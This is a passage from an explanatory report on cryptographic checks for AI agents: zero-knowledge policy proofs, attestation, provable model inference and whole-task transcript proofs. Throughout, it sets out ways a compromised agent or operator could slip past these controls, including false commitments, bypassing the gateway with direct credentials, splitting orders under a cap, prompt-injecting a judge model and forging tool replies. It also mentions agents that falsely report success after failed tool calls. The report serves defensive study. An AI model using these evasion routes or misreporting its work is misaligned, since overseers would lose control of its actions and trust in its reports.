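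On one virtual processor core, Gopalakrishna measured 6.2 milliseconds to make a proof and 1.0 millisecond to check it. The preprint's abstract gives these figures, and a proof size of 608 bytes, for a whole threshold check, but its results table lists them for a single range proof, and the cap needs two. A full check may therefore take up to twice as long, and a combined proof would be 672 bytes by the preprint's formula. Even that time would fit within the 10 to 50 milliseconds that Gopalakrishna allows for a real-time tool call.

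The only time reported for the complete process, about 1.5 seconds, is for the slow digit-by-digit version. The estimate for the fast version adds up the times for the separate steps and leaves out reading data and sending messages.

Gopalakrishna's figures are nevertheless much stronger evidence than those in the paper that first proposed the idea, *The Aegis Protocol* (Adapala and Alugubelly, 2025). Its system combines agent identities, encryption designed to resist quantum computers, and zero-knowledge proofs that an action complies with a policy. Adapala and Alugubelly reported a median proving time of 2.79 seconds, but they didn't generate any proofs. Their simulation drew the times at random from a distribution whose median they had set to about 2.79 seconds, based on published benchmarks.

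Their attack results have a similar weakness. None of 20,000 simulated attacks succeeded, but the attackers never adapted to the system's responses, and the simulation did not run the real cryptography. There is also little need for a proof in their example policy, which checks that an agent's clearance is at least as high as the classification of some data. Both numbers are public, so the verifier could compare them itself.

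Gopalakrishna reports eleven adversarial experiments run against real code for the Proof Gateway, all of which came out as intended. The gateway rejected altered proofs, proofs replayed with another nonce or rule version, and rules without the governance team's signature. It also detected an edited log entry. In one experiment, a malicious prover tried to pass off a 2 as a binary digit, and all 2,000 randomised forgeries failed. Nineteen further checks covered the live exchanges between agents, including an order that arrived with no proof.

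These tests can find careless mistakes, but they cannot establish soundness. If a bug let through one random forgery in a million, 2,000 attempts would miss it 99.8% of the time, and an attacker would look for the bug rather than guess. Gopalakrishna therefore calls the forgery experiment a sanity check and relies on the published security proofs of the underlying methods. The threat model also assumes that nobody has compromised the gateway or stolen the governance team's signing keys.

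### Is it the right number?

The range proofs concern only the number in the commitment, like the proof about the valve buyer's sealed limit. A compromised agent that controls the commitment could commit to $7.35 million when the order is for $12.5 million. Gopalakrishna calls this the source-integrity gap and considers it a more serious limitation than the overhead of proving.

One way to narrow the gap is to have the database sign the commitment and to run the prover next to the database, so that the agent never handles the amount. Alternatively, the database can send the agent the amount with a signature that ties it to the commitment. The agent then sees the amount but doesn't have to pass it on to other agents.

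A gate that reads the database directly avoids the problem. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a system that intercepts an agent's tool calls and takes the relevant facts from the authoritative records, so the agent cannot get past a rule by claiming that the customer has already approved. This may be enough for many uses of the Proof Gateway, whose main setting is a single company with several departments. But the gate then has access to every amount, and this approach doesn't help the valve supplier, which can't read the buyer's records.

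For a verifier in that position, Gopalakrishna adds trusted hardware. This is a processor region closed to its owner that can sign a statement, or attestation, about which program it is running. If the attestation merely travelled alongside the proof, an attacker could take a genuine attestation and pair it with a proof from a different program. The Proof Gateway prevents this by linking them in both directions:

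- The attestation contains a hash of the commitment, the rule and its version, the nonce and the order reference. It therefore cannot vouch for any other commitment.
- The Fiat–Shamir hash for the proof includes a hash of the attestation. If someone swaps the attestation, the proof no longer passes.

The attestation and the proof use the same nonce so that an attacker cannot combine a fresh attestation with an old proof that is still valid. The governance team also signs a fingerprint of the program that is allowed to make the commitment, so a compromised agent cannot use its own program instead. The team has to sign a new fingerprint every time developers rebuild the program.

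Gopalakrishna has tested this design only with a mock attestation authority. The authority's master key comes from a publicly known seed, so anyone could forge its statements. The tests show that the gateway accepts matching pairs of attestations and proofs and rejects mismatched ones. They give no evidence that the system would withstand someone who controls the machine.

The Proof Gateway's attestation time on real hardware is also unknown. The company Sahara AI measured roughly 100 milliseconds per attestation when it tested a different attestation system for agents on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. If the Proof Gateway's attestations took as long, they would take far longer than the proof itself.

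An attestation identifies the program that made the commitment, but not the data the program was given. A Nitro enclave has no network connection of its own and reaches the database through the host machine, which an attacker may control. Gopalakrishna therefore proposes that the program inside the enclave open an encrypted connection to the database. The information the program uses to recognise the database must be part of the fingerprinted code, so that the host cannot redirect the connection to a false database. The host could then delay or block the data but not read or change it. Gopalakrishna has specified this arrangement but not measured it. It also would not catch an amount that somebody entered wrongly in the database.

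### Rules that need judgement

A spending cap or membership of an approved list is easy to turn into arithmetic, and so are several such conditions joined by "and" and "or". Gopalakrishna gives "is this communication client-appropriate?" as an example of a rule that doesn't translate into arithmetic. A circuit can count the words in a message, but nobody knows how to write "appropriate" as a set of equations.

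NiyamAI, a system that Katkar and colleagues presented in 2026, is a partial solution. According to Gopalakrishna's account, a separate model acts as judge, and the agent's tool call goes ahead only with a SNARK showing that the judge ran correctly. The agent therefore cannot skip the judge or make up its verdict. The proof hides the judge's internal parameters, but not the material it judges.

But a judge that runs correctly can still reach the wrong verdict. If a prompt injection hidden in the message leads the judge to approve it, the proof is still valid. *KNOX* (2026), which uses attestation for a similar check, says that a verifier can establish which judge ran, what input it received and what it answered, but whether the answer is correct depends on the judge. An operator can measure the judge's error rate on cases with known answers, but the rate may be higher when someone is trying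 to fool the judge. The proof's soundness is a much stronger guarantee than a measured error rate, but it covers only the claim that the judge ran.

A firm can sometimes avoid the problem by replacing a fuzzy rule with a stricter, structured one. For instance, it might let its agent send clients only messages from an approved list. Compliance is then easy to prove, but the agent becomes less useful.

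### Traffic and ways around the gateway

The proof hides the amount but not the request for the proof. That request reveals to the gateway which rule an agent invoked, for whom and when, and may reveal the same to someone watching the network. A competitor could infer from a burst of checks against the trading cap that a large client is active. Gopalakrishna suggests sending dummy requests or grouping real ones together, but hasn't tested either. Dummy requests add work, and grouping delays orders.

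A gateway that denies by default can block only the actions that pass through it. If the trading agent has a password for the exchange's website, for example, it can place the $12.5 million order there. The operator has to find and remove any access that bypasses the gateway, which is ordinary security work that cryptography doesn't replace.

The rule itself may leave a gap, even when there is no other route. A cap on each order does not stop an agent from splitting $12.5 million into two orders of $6.25 million and proving that each is within the limit. Pedersen commitments offer a possible remedy, which the preprint does not include. The gateway could multiply the commitments from all of a client's orders that day and require a range proof for the total. This would enforce a daily limit without revealing the total or any single order to the gateway.

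### A permitted action may differ from the one that happens

Once the gateway has allowed an order, something still has to place it. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, examine this step in more detail and define authorisation as a statement that ties together four things: the agent making the request, the exact request, its circumstances, and the policy that the request satisfies. Leaving one out would allow a particular kind of abuse. Without the agent's identity, for example, another agent could use the proof, and without the exact request, a proof for a harmless action could authorise a harmful one.

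Even with all four in place, a valid proof does not show that the agent's software then carries out the same request, because the proof covers only a description of the action and the software acts afterwards. For the trading order, the exchange could close much of this gap. It has to learn the amount to fill the order, so it could also ask for the secret number r and check that the amount matches the commitment. For an action that no independent party sees, such as deleting a file on the agent's own machine, the verifier would need evidence from the machine itself.

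Circumstances can also change between the check and the action, for example if a client withdraws money after the gateway has approved the order. *LEANGUARD* deals with this by attaching a revision number to the records a decision depends on. It also records each approved call before the tool runs, so an agent cannot repeat a one-time action while the result of the first attempt is still unknown.

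Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández built a prototype that covers part of their definition. It ties a proof to an agent and to a hash of its plan, but not yet to the circumstances, and the policy is fixed in the circuit. Making a proof took 352 milliseconds and checking it took 309, on a faster computer than Gopalakrishna's. These times include starting the software from scratch for each proof, so the method itself isn't necessarily fifty times slower. The prototype uses Groth16, a SNARK that needs a trusted setup.

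They also warn that the circuit may not express the policy the organisation intended. If a developer wrote the trading cap in dollars when the amounts are in cents, the cap would be $100,000, and the firm would notice quickly because the gateway would reject legitimate orders. A mistake that set the cap too high would be harder to spot, because every order would pass with a valid proof.

If the trading agent delegates part of its task to a second agent, the second agent can prove that its own request satisfies a policy, but not that the first agent had the authority to delegate. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández propose that each agent in the chain should also prove that its permissions are no broader than those of the agent before it. They have not yet formalized or tested this condition.

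## Can an agent prove which model produced its output?

An inference proof can settle the valve supplier's doubt about which model is making the buyer's decisions. It shows that a stated output came from running the model with a given fingerprint on a stated input. The fingerprint is a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training.

### The exact statement

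Solberg (2026) spells out the statement for Sable, a proof system from the company MoonMath.ai. The public statement consists of the fingerprint, the prompt, the reply, the rules for choosing each word, and a random number from the client. A valid proof shows that the model produces exactly this reply to this prompt under these rules, and that the reply ends where the model ended it. Without the last condition, the beginning of any genuine reply would also pass, so the buyer's agent could cut "We offer €80,000 and will pay for delivery" down to "We offer €80,000".

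The supplier shouldn't rely on the buyer's agent for the fingerprint. If the weights are public, anyone can recompute it. If they are secret, the supplier needs the fingerprint published by the developer or a record of the one it saw last time. Solberg also requires a fingerprint of the model's fixed constants and tables, because a server that chose its own tables could change the model's behaviour without changing the weights.

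The prompt is a bigger problem because Sable's verifier has to see all of it, including any instructions the operator placed before the conversation, and the buyer's instructions may contain the €95,000 limit. A zero-knowledge system can treat the instructions as part of the secret witness, as *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes, but the supplier would then learn much less from the proof. Someone on the buyer's staff could write the offer by hand and put it in the hidden prompt after the instruction "Reply with the following text", and the proof would still be valid. To rule this out, the buyer would at least have to commit to its instructions before the negotiation and use the same commitment for every offer. It may be simpler to leave the limit out of the prompt and let a separate gateway enforce it, as the Proof Gateway does with its trading cap.

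### Random choices

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It scores every possible token, and the software around it usually picks one at random, favouring those with high scores. For example, the next word could be "accept" with weight 6, "counter" with weight 3 or "decline" with weight 1. The software then draws a random number from 0 to 9, where 0 to 5 gives "accept", 6 to 8 gives "counter" and 9 gives "decline". If the buyer could choose that number, it could pick 9 and prove that "decline" was a correct output.

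Sable therefore calculates its random numbers by hashing the client's number together with the fingerprint, the prompt and the rules. A server could still refuse to answer until a client's number gave a favourable result, so Solberg suggests that clients count refusals.

In a negotiation, the client is also an opponent, so a supplier that knew the prompt and had the weights could privately try random numbers until it found one that made the buyer's agent accept. The two agents can prevent this by each committing cryptographically to a random number, then revealing both numbers and hashing them together. Alternatively, the buyer's agent can use greedy decoding, which always takes the highest-scoring token and needs no random numbers.

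### Keeping the weights secret

Sable is not zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a small random sample of the encoded weights, and anyone who collects half of the encoding can work out the rest. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to recover the weights of a closed model, and therefore recommends the system only for models whose weights are already public.

Anthropic's FlashProve, an open-source research prototype from November 2026, hides the weights. Its commitment includes secret randomness, which the proofs gradually use up. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the commitment takes about 39 minutes to make and covers roughly 16 million requests, after which the provider has to make a new one.

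Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) points out that the model's architecture stays visible. It also reports Anthropic's warning that the time taken to generate a proof might leak information about the weights. The prototype does not protect against this.

### Turning a model into whole numbers

Models normally calculate with floating-point numbers, which are decimals rounded to a limited number of digits. The rounding depends on the order of the additions, so the same model can give slightly different results on different hardware, or when the server handles several requests together. If such a difference changes one token, every token after it can change too. A proof needs a calculation with only one right answer. Proof systems also work with whole numbers in a finite field, where results are remainders after division by a prime.

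The developer therefore converts the model to integers, a step called quantisation. At a scale of 1/128, for example, a weight of 0.37 becomes 47, which stands for about 0.367. Sable stores every weight as an integer from −127 to 127 and keeps the scales separately.

A check that compares only remainders can miss an error. For example, 5 × 6 = 30 leaves a remainder of 7 after division by 23, so a prover could claim that the product is 7 and still satisfy the equation. Sable uses the prime 2,130,706,433. The longest sums in its ordinary layers have 32,768 terms of at most 127 × 127 each, so they total at most about 529 million, which is too small to wrap around. Solberg proves a similar bound for every other step.

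The integer model's outputs differ somewhat from the original's. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, ranked the same token first as the 16-bit version at only 86.3% of positions in a standard collection of Wikipedia text. It also predicted the text somewhat worse. For two newer Qwen3 models, scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics fell by at most 1.7 percentage points.

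### Checking a matrix product at random

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices. A small example shows how to check a product without repeating the multiplication:

- A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]]
- B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]
- the prover's claimed product C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

The verifier picks a random vector, here r = (1, 3), and multiplies each side by it. On the left, C × r is (19 + 3 × 22, 43 + 3 × 50) = (85, 193). On the right, the verifier first computes B × r = (5 + 18, 7 + 24) = (23, 31), and then A × (23, 31) = (23 + 62, 69 + 124) = (85, 193), which matches the left side.

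If the prover writes 51 instead of 50, the left side becomes (85, 196) while the right side stays (85, 193), so the verifier rejects the product.

The prover must fix C before it learns r. Otherwise it could change the bottom row to (40, 51), which also gives 40 + 153 = 193. If the entries of r are random elements of a field of size q, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/q. With Sable's prime, that would be about one in two billion, which is too high for a prover that can try repeatedly, so the system draws its random numbers from a larger field with about 2¹²⁴ elements.

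Rūsiņš Freivalds published this check in 1977. For two 5,000-by-5,000 matrices, ordinary matrix multiplication requires multiplying 125 billion pairs of numbers, while the check requires 75 million.

### Sum-check

The supplier cannot run Freivalds's check, because the check requires all of A and B, and B contains the secret weights. The sum-check protocol, published in 1990, reduces the whole calculation to a claim about a single point.

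Take the second number from the example, 193 = 3 × 23 + 4 × 31. The first factors are 3 and 4, and the line 3 + t passes through them at t = 0 and t = 1. The second factors, 23 and 31, lie on the line 23 + 8t. The protocol then runs as follows:

1. The prover multiplies the two lines and sends the result, 69 + 47t + 8t².
2. The verifier adds its values at t = 0 and t = 1. These are 69 and 124, and the sum is 193 as claimed.
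3. The verifier picks a random point, say t = 5, where the polynomial equals 504.
4. The prover states the values of the two lines at that point, 8 and 63. Their product is 504, so the verifier accepts, provided that those two values are genuine.

A prover that claimed 196 would need a different polynomial, such as 69 + 50t + 8t². This passes the second step but gives 519 at t = 5 instead of 504. Two different polynomials of this degree agree at two points at most, so in a large field the false claim almost certainly fails.

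This example needs only one round because the sum has two terms. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes twelve rounds.

The verifier still has to know that 8 and 63 are genuine. The value 63 depends on the weights, so the prover opens its commitment to them at the corresponding point. The value 8 depends on this layer's inputs, which are the previous layer's outputs, so it becomes a claim about that previous layer. The proof works backwards this way until it reaches the prompt, which the supplier can check directly.

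### Lookup tables

Some steps in a model don't consist of additions and multiplications. Softmax, for instance, uses the exponential function to turn a list of scores into shares that add up to one. A proof system can replace the function with a public table. Sable subtracts each score from the highest one and looks up the result in a table that gives the exponential in units of 1/1,024. In such a table, differences of 0, 1 and 2 might correspond to 1,024, 377 and 139. Dividing these by their total of 1,540 gives shares of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%.

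The prover then has to show that every pair it used, such as (1, 377), appears in the table. LogUp, a common method, combines each pair into a single number a and adds the fractions 1/(Z − a) for a random Z. If the table contains 2, 5 and 7, and the calculation used 5, 5 and 2, the total should be 2/(Z − 5) + 1/(Z − 2). A false entry of 6 would add 1/(Z − 6), which a combination of table entries could match only by a very unlikely coincidence.

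Large models make this harder. In a finite field with prime p, adding the same fraction p times gives zero, so a prover that used a false entry exactly p times would escape detection. Solberg counts about 700 billion lookups for a text of 16,384 tokens, more than 300 times Sable's prime. Sable prevents the attack by splitting the lookups into groups of fewer than p.

### What researchers have proved so far

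The table gives reported results for five systems. The figures for zkLLM and for zkGPT's running time come from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), which warns that differences in hardware, security level and input length make such results hard to compare.

| System | Model | Hardware | Reported speed | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | one A100 GPU | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | one pass through the model |
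| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | CPU server | 21.8 s | one token |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2; Gemma 3 | CPU servers | 174 and 86 tokens a minute | the whole reply |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | one RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | the whole reply, with sampling; not zero-knowledge |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, about 400 billion parameters | one H100 GPU | about 110 tokens a second | by default, one token |

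zkLLM showed that proofs were possible for models with billions of parameters, at close to a quarter of an hour per pass. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *zkGPT*, used a much smaller model, but made proofs for it about 185 times faster than ZKML, an earlier general-purpose system.

Researchers disagree about how much zkGPT and zkLLM proved. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token and says that zkLLM covers only specific components, such as softmax. Xia and colleagues list both as proving a full pass. Six of *DeepProve*'s ten authors are affiliated with Lagrange Labs, which develops proof technology, so they have an interest in being first.

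DeepProve's own contribution is a proof of the complete reply. A reply of 500 tokens might seem to need 500 proofs, since the model runs once for each token. But a single pass over the finished text gives the scores at every position, so the prover can use that pass to show that each token follows correctly from the text before it. Verification takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. (zkAgent, a system designed for whole agent tasks, reports about 0.3 seconds per generated token for GPT-2.)

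*OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) divides inference into reusable operations, gives each a non-interactive proof, and combines these into a proof for the whole model. The preprint reports that this outperforms earlier end-to-end systems. Such a design must also prove that all the operations belong to the same run, as a zkVM must for the parts of its processor circuit.

ZK-DeepSeek shows how large the gap can be between proving a model's components and proving the whole model. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, Wang (2025) converted DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, to integers, increasing its size from 680 GB to 2.5 TB. Wang calls the result a fully SNARK-verifiable language model, but timed only eight separate components on 24 tokens and reported no proof of a complete layer or of the whole model.

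One of those components, a matrix product involving 3.7 million weights, took 204,138 seconds (more than two days) to prove. About 95% of that time went into proofs about the weights, and the prover can reuse those proofs for other inputs. Each new input would still take about two and a half hours, and this component is only a tiny fraction of the model. Wang ran the proofs on an ordinary processor and expects a GPU version to be several orders of magnitude faster.

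FlashProve is much closer to a full proof at this scale, but its main speed benchmark checked only one generated token per request, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. Anthropic also tested a version that checks every token and found no measurable slowdown, but that version applies a looser test than greedy decoding. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling. According to Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, it accepts a shortened reply as complete.

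Anthropic's team proved the protocol secure in the proof assistant Lean, but the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the fast code match. The fast verifier could therefore contain the kind of software error that has affected other proof systems.

The startup Attestable claims 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company labels these results alpha. Infobae reports that it has not released its code.

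### Which costs grow with the model

FlashProve's test model, Llama 4 Maverick, has more than 3,000 times as many parameters as GPT-2, which dates from 2019. It is in the same size range as large open models such as DeepSeek-V3. Developers of the leading closed models generally don't publish their sizes, so outsiders can't say exactly how Maverick compares with them. Maverick is a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network, so the prover has to process about 17 billion parameters per token instead of 400 billion.

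Input length is now a more obvious limit. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, or about two pages of text. An agent's instructions, product data and message history can easily exceed that. Sable's longest test used 16,384 tokens, and Attestable's limit is similar.

The costs grow in different ways:

- The cost of opening the commitment to the weights depends mainly on the model. Xia and colleagues measured this for low-rank fine-tuning, a cheap form of training, and found that it stayed nearly constant as inputs grew from 64 to 2,048 tokens.
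- The prover has to account for every intermediate value, and the number of these grows with both the model and the text. For 16,384 tokens, Sable's record contains about 600 billion numbers, nearly 20 times the number of weights in the model.
- Attention, the step in which each token draws on all the earlier ones, grows with the square of the length. Sable proved four separate texts of 4,096 tokens in 253 seconds, but a single text of 16,384 tokens took 398 seconds.

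Too little memory can also make a proof impossible rather than just slow. In tests by Xia and colleagues, one fine-tuning step for a 13-billion-parameter model did not fit on a 40 GB graphics processor but ran on an 80 GB one.

In Anthropic's measurements, proving took about 72 times the GPU time of an ordinary server on average, and about 94 times at the heaviest load. Solberg reports 41 to 50 times for Sable, but relative to running the same integer model. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents at public GPU prices, which is negligible for an €80,000 order.

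The delay may matter more in a negotiation. Sable takes a minute and a half for such a proof. FlashProve is fastest when it proves 24 requests at once, but at 110 tokens a second a full batch takes nearly four minutes. The supplier could reasonably ask for a proof of only the final offer. Some lighter methods, such as the one in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), reduce the computation needed but give a weaker, statistical guarantee.

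### Proving the model that actually runs

Song objects that systems like FlashProve prove claims about integer versions of models, and that no provider serves these versions. Ticong reports a test that supports this objection. Anthropic's researchers compared 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference with the integer model, and none matched the integer model's top choice at every position. An honest provider serving the floating-point version would therefore often be unable to produce a strict proof.

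Song's alternative leaves the provider's normal software unchanged. The prover commits to a record of the run, and a hash then selects random pieces of it to check, allowing for rounding errors. The guarantee is much weaker. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every reply and still pass. That may be enough to catch a provider that secretly switches to a cheaper model. It doesn't help the valve supplier, because the price in an offer may be only a few tokens long and could be replaced without failing the check. Stricter settings are possible but require more resources. Song is an independent researcher whose claims nobody has yet reviewed, and the preprint's main timing, 450 seconds, is for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

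A buyer that runs its own model can avoid the mismatch by using the integer version from the start. But if it rents a model from another company, it doesn't have the weights, so it cannot make the proof. The provider would have to offer proofs as a service, and Anthropic has not announced plans to add FlashProve to its commercial products.

### Correct computation and correct answers

An inference proof doesn't show that the output is true. If the buyer's model writes that the valves must withstand 10 bar when the specification requires 16, the proof is still valid, because the model did write that. As with NiyamAI's judge, a prompt injection doesn't invalidate the proof either, because the planted text is part of the input. If somebody tampered with the model during training, the fingerprint covers the altered weights. An output with a valid proof could even be an attack on the supplier's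 agent. Song states that the proof doesn't cover whether information from outside tools is true.

Still, an inference proof can make an answer more credible if somebody has tested the model. Help Net Security notes that outside evaluators currently cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one the provider serves. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model misstates its spending authority in 2 of 1,000 test negotiations. Without a proof that the same model wrote an agent's offer, a supplier cannot know whether that figure applies to the agent. The evaluator would have to test the integer version of the model, since the original may behave differently.

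The error rate also applies only to conversations similar to the tests, and the buyer has some control over how similar the conversation is. It could look for an unusual prompt that makes the model overstate its authority, or try a hundred wordings and prove only the reply it likes best, and the proof would still be valid. The supplier can limit this by insisting on a fixed prompt format before the negotiation starts and checking that the proved input contains the messages it sent.

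## Can one proof cover a whole task, its tools and the program that ran it?

The buyer's offer of €80,000 may be the last step of a longer task. The agent might first look up the valves' pressure rating on a certifier's website and work out the delivery cost with a small program, running its language model after each result. An ordinary program runs this loop by sending text to the model, carrying out the tool calls in the model's output, and adding the results to the text.

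Even if the supplier receives a valid inference proof for every model call it is shown, the buyer could have invented the website's answer, because an inference proof treats that answer as ordinary input. The buyer could also have left out a call in which the model advised against the deal, or swapped the controlling program for one that ignores the model and sends its own offer.

A task can go wrong in these places even if no one cheats. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) describes agents that report success after a tool call has timed out, returned an error or never run. Rhodes and Kang (2026) argue in *Proof of Execution* that once an agent reads regulated data and changes records, a plausible final output does not show that it acted correctly.

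### One pass over the whole transcript

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *zkAgent*, present a proof system for a complete agent run. They worry mainly about the company that hosts the model and its tools, which could substitute another model or fabricate a tool result to steer the agent. The method works roughly as follows:

1. The agent runs normally and leaves a transcript, with the request, the model's words, the tool calls and the tool results in order.
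2. Each tool result gets its own proof of where it came from. A zkTLS proof covers data from a web server, and a zkVM proof covers the output of a program.
3. The prover runs the model once over the finished transcript and proves that pass, including the choice of each token.
4. The system ties the tool results in the transcript to their separate proofs and produces a single proof for the whole run.

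One pass is enough, as with a proof of a single reply, because attention is causal, meaning that each position in the text can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Suppose, as a simplification, that attention just averages the values it can draw on, and the first three tokens have the values 2, 4 and 9. The results at those positions are 2, 3 and 5. If a tool then returns a fourth token with the value 1, those results stay the same. Without the causal rule, every position would average all four values and get 4, so the final pass would not match what the model computed when it wrote the earlier words.

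To prove 512 tokens in a single pass, the prover processes 512 positions, instead of 131,328 with a separate proof for each token. The single pass also makes it hard to remove a step, because if someone deletes a tool result from the middle, the model would usually no longer produce the words that follow it.

For this to work, the integer version of the model must give the same numbers in the final pass as it did during the run. If the rounding scale depended on the text, a large value near the end could change how the system rounds earlier values. zkAgent therefore sets the scale from the weights alone, and its scheme guarantees that an honest prover can complete a proof.

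On GPT-2 with a 512-token transcript, proving took 0.40 seconds per token, or about three and a half minutes in total, and verification took 0.42 seconds. A proving time of about 0.3 seconds per token is also quoted. Wang and colleagues report that proving at 0.40 seconds per token is 767 times faster than with zkGPT. That ratio implies that zkGPT takes about 307 seconds per token, whereas its published time for one token is 21.8 seconds. Longer text or different hardware may explain the gap, but the speed-up depends on the test conditions.

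Wang and colleagues also proved a run of a coding assistant in 99.74 seconds and verified the proof in 0.28 seconds. The abstract does not name the model or give the transcript's length, so this result is weak evidence about the coding agents that companies use today. At the GPT-2 rate, 99.74 seconds would cover only about 250 tokens. They list the paper as under review at USENIX Security.

Basu (2026) argues in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* that proofs taking minutes are useless for a personal assistant that has to answer in under a second. The force of this objection depends on the task, since a valve order can wait a few minutes. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) suggests proving only the critical reasoning steps, or relying on trusted hardware at first and supplying the proof later. A late proof could expose a false offer, but by then the supplier might already have reserved the stock.

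Basu also objects that a model can correctly compute a false answer. This objection applies to whole transcripts as much as to single model calls, so someone still has to compare the agent's claims with the tool results.

### Whom zkTLS requires you to trust

TLS is the protocol that secures ordinary web connections. When the agent connects to a website, the website proves its identity with a certificate, and the two sides agree on secret keys. Each later message carries a tag that only a holder of the keys can calculate, so the agent knows that a correctly tagged reply came from the website. But the agent also holds the keys and could have forged the reply, so the supplier cannot rely on the agent's record of the connection.

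For example, suppose the tag is the remainder when the message times the key is divided by 23, and the key is 5. The website reports a rating of 10 bar with the tag 4, because 10 × 5 = 50, which leaves a remainder of 4. The agent can change the rating to 16 and calculate the matching tag, 11, because 16 × 5 = 80, which leaves a remainder of 11, so both messages pass the check.

Many zkTLS systems prevent this with a notary, a separate server that takes part in the connection. In TLSNotary, an open-source protocol, the agent and the notary each hold a share of the key, such as 2 and 3 in the example, and calculate jointly without showing each other their shares. The agent must commit to the reply before it learns the whole key, so it cannot forge a tag in time. The notary signs the commitment without seeing the text, and the agent can later reveal part of the reply or prove something about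 it. In another design, the notary relays the encrypted traffic and keeps a record of it.

The supplier then has to trust that the notary isn't colluding with the buyer, since together they could forge any reply. The supplier could act as the notary itself, but it would have to be online during the connection, and its record might not convince an auditor who suspected the two firms of working together. The supplier also relies on the organisations that issue website certificates. If the certifier's website gives a wrong rating, zkTLS proves only that the website sent it.

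*TessPay* (2026), a payment system for agents, uses TLSNotary to record the delegation of a task, the model's reply and the tool call. It combines these records under one hash, and an escrow contract checks the result before releasing the money. The customer has to trust the verification service that witnesses these steps. *VET Your Agent* (2025) also accepts notarised connections as one of several kinds of evidence against a host that tampers with an agent.

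A tool that is an ordinary program doesn't need a notary. The buyer could prove its delivery-cost calculation in a zkVM, although the proof wouldn't show where the prices used in the calculation came from.

### The program's hash as its identity

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes BAID, a system that focuses on the program that controls an agent. An agent normally identifies itself by signing with a private key, which shows that it has the key but not which program is running. Someone who steals the key can run different code under the agent's name. BAID instead builds the identity from a hash of the program, a hash of its settings file and an identifier for its owner. The owner registers this identity on a blockchain, and a zkVM proves that the registered program carried out the run.

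Recursion links each turn of the task to the next. Suppose the agent reads the budget in turn 1, gets approval in turn 2 and places the order in turn 3. The program for turn 3 checks the proof of turn 2 and starts from the state where turn 2 ended, so the operator can't skip the approval, rearrange the turns or insert an old approval from another task.

Lin and colleagues built a prototype with the RISC Zero zkVM on an Apple M1 computer. It first proved a face check of the owner and a check of the settings file, then three turns of a task. Proving took about 162 seconds altogether, although the program itself ran for less than a tenth of a second. Checking the final proof took 93 milliseconds. Lin and colleagues claim in the appendix that the final proof stays between 150 and 250 kilobytes however long the task is, but the measured proofs grew by about 250 kilobytes per turn and reached 1.2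 megabytes after three turns. At that rate, the proof for a 100-turn task would be about 25 megabytes.

The BAID protocol that Lin and colleagues specify doesn't prove the language model's computation, though accounts of BAID differ on this. The program calls a remote service such as OpenAI's, and the zkVM is supposed to check that the reply came from that service and that the program processed it correctly. BAID can therefore work with a closed model whose weights the operator doesn't have, and the computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on the model's size. But the provider could switch to a cheaper model without invalidating the proof, which is the fraud that zkAgent aims to catch.

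Even the authentication of replies appears to have a gap. The prover supplies the connection's secret keys as private input, and Lin and colleagues don't mention a notary, which would close the gap. An operator could open a genuine connection to OpenAI, write a false reply and calculate its tag, as in the pressure-rating example. Lin and colleagues say that forging a reply would require breaking TLS, but that is true only for an outsider, not for an operator who holds the keys.

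The face check has a similar problem. The zkVM compares a fresh camera reading with a stored template, and both are private inputs. Anyone who controls the machine and can read the template could submit a copy of it as the fresh reading and get a perfect match. The paper's threat model includes attackers who control the machine, so the camera would need a way to authenticate its readings.

### What the hash leaves out

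If BAID had a notary and an authenticated camera, the supplier could be confident that a particular program ran, but it would still need to know what it can infer about the agent from that program's hash.

Any update changes the hash, even if it only corrects a spelling mistake. BAID's registry lets the owner record the new version and keeps a history of changes. The supplier can then see that the owner approved the update, but its experience with the old version may no longer apply. The supplier would have to test the new version or rely on someone who has.

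An agent can also change substantially while its hash stays the same. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, points out that BAID's program hash doesn't cover tools that the agent discovers while running. In one of Zhou's examples, an agent certified for writing and testing code acquires a web browser from a plugin marketplace, and its credentials remain valid. Zhou proposes certificates that include a hash of the complete tool list, with each tool's version, code and permissions. If the current list doesn't match the certificate, the agent loses access until someone authorises the change.

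This repair is incomplete for closed-source tools because their code isn't available. The certificate covers only a public description, and the owner can change what the tool does without changing that description. The verifier also needs the real tool list. If a compromised agent reports the list itself, it can leave out the browser.

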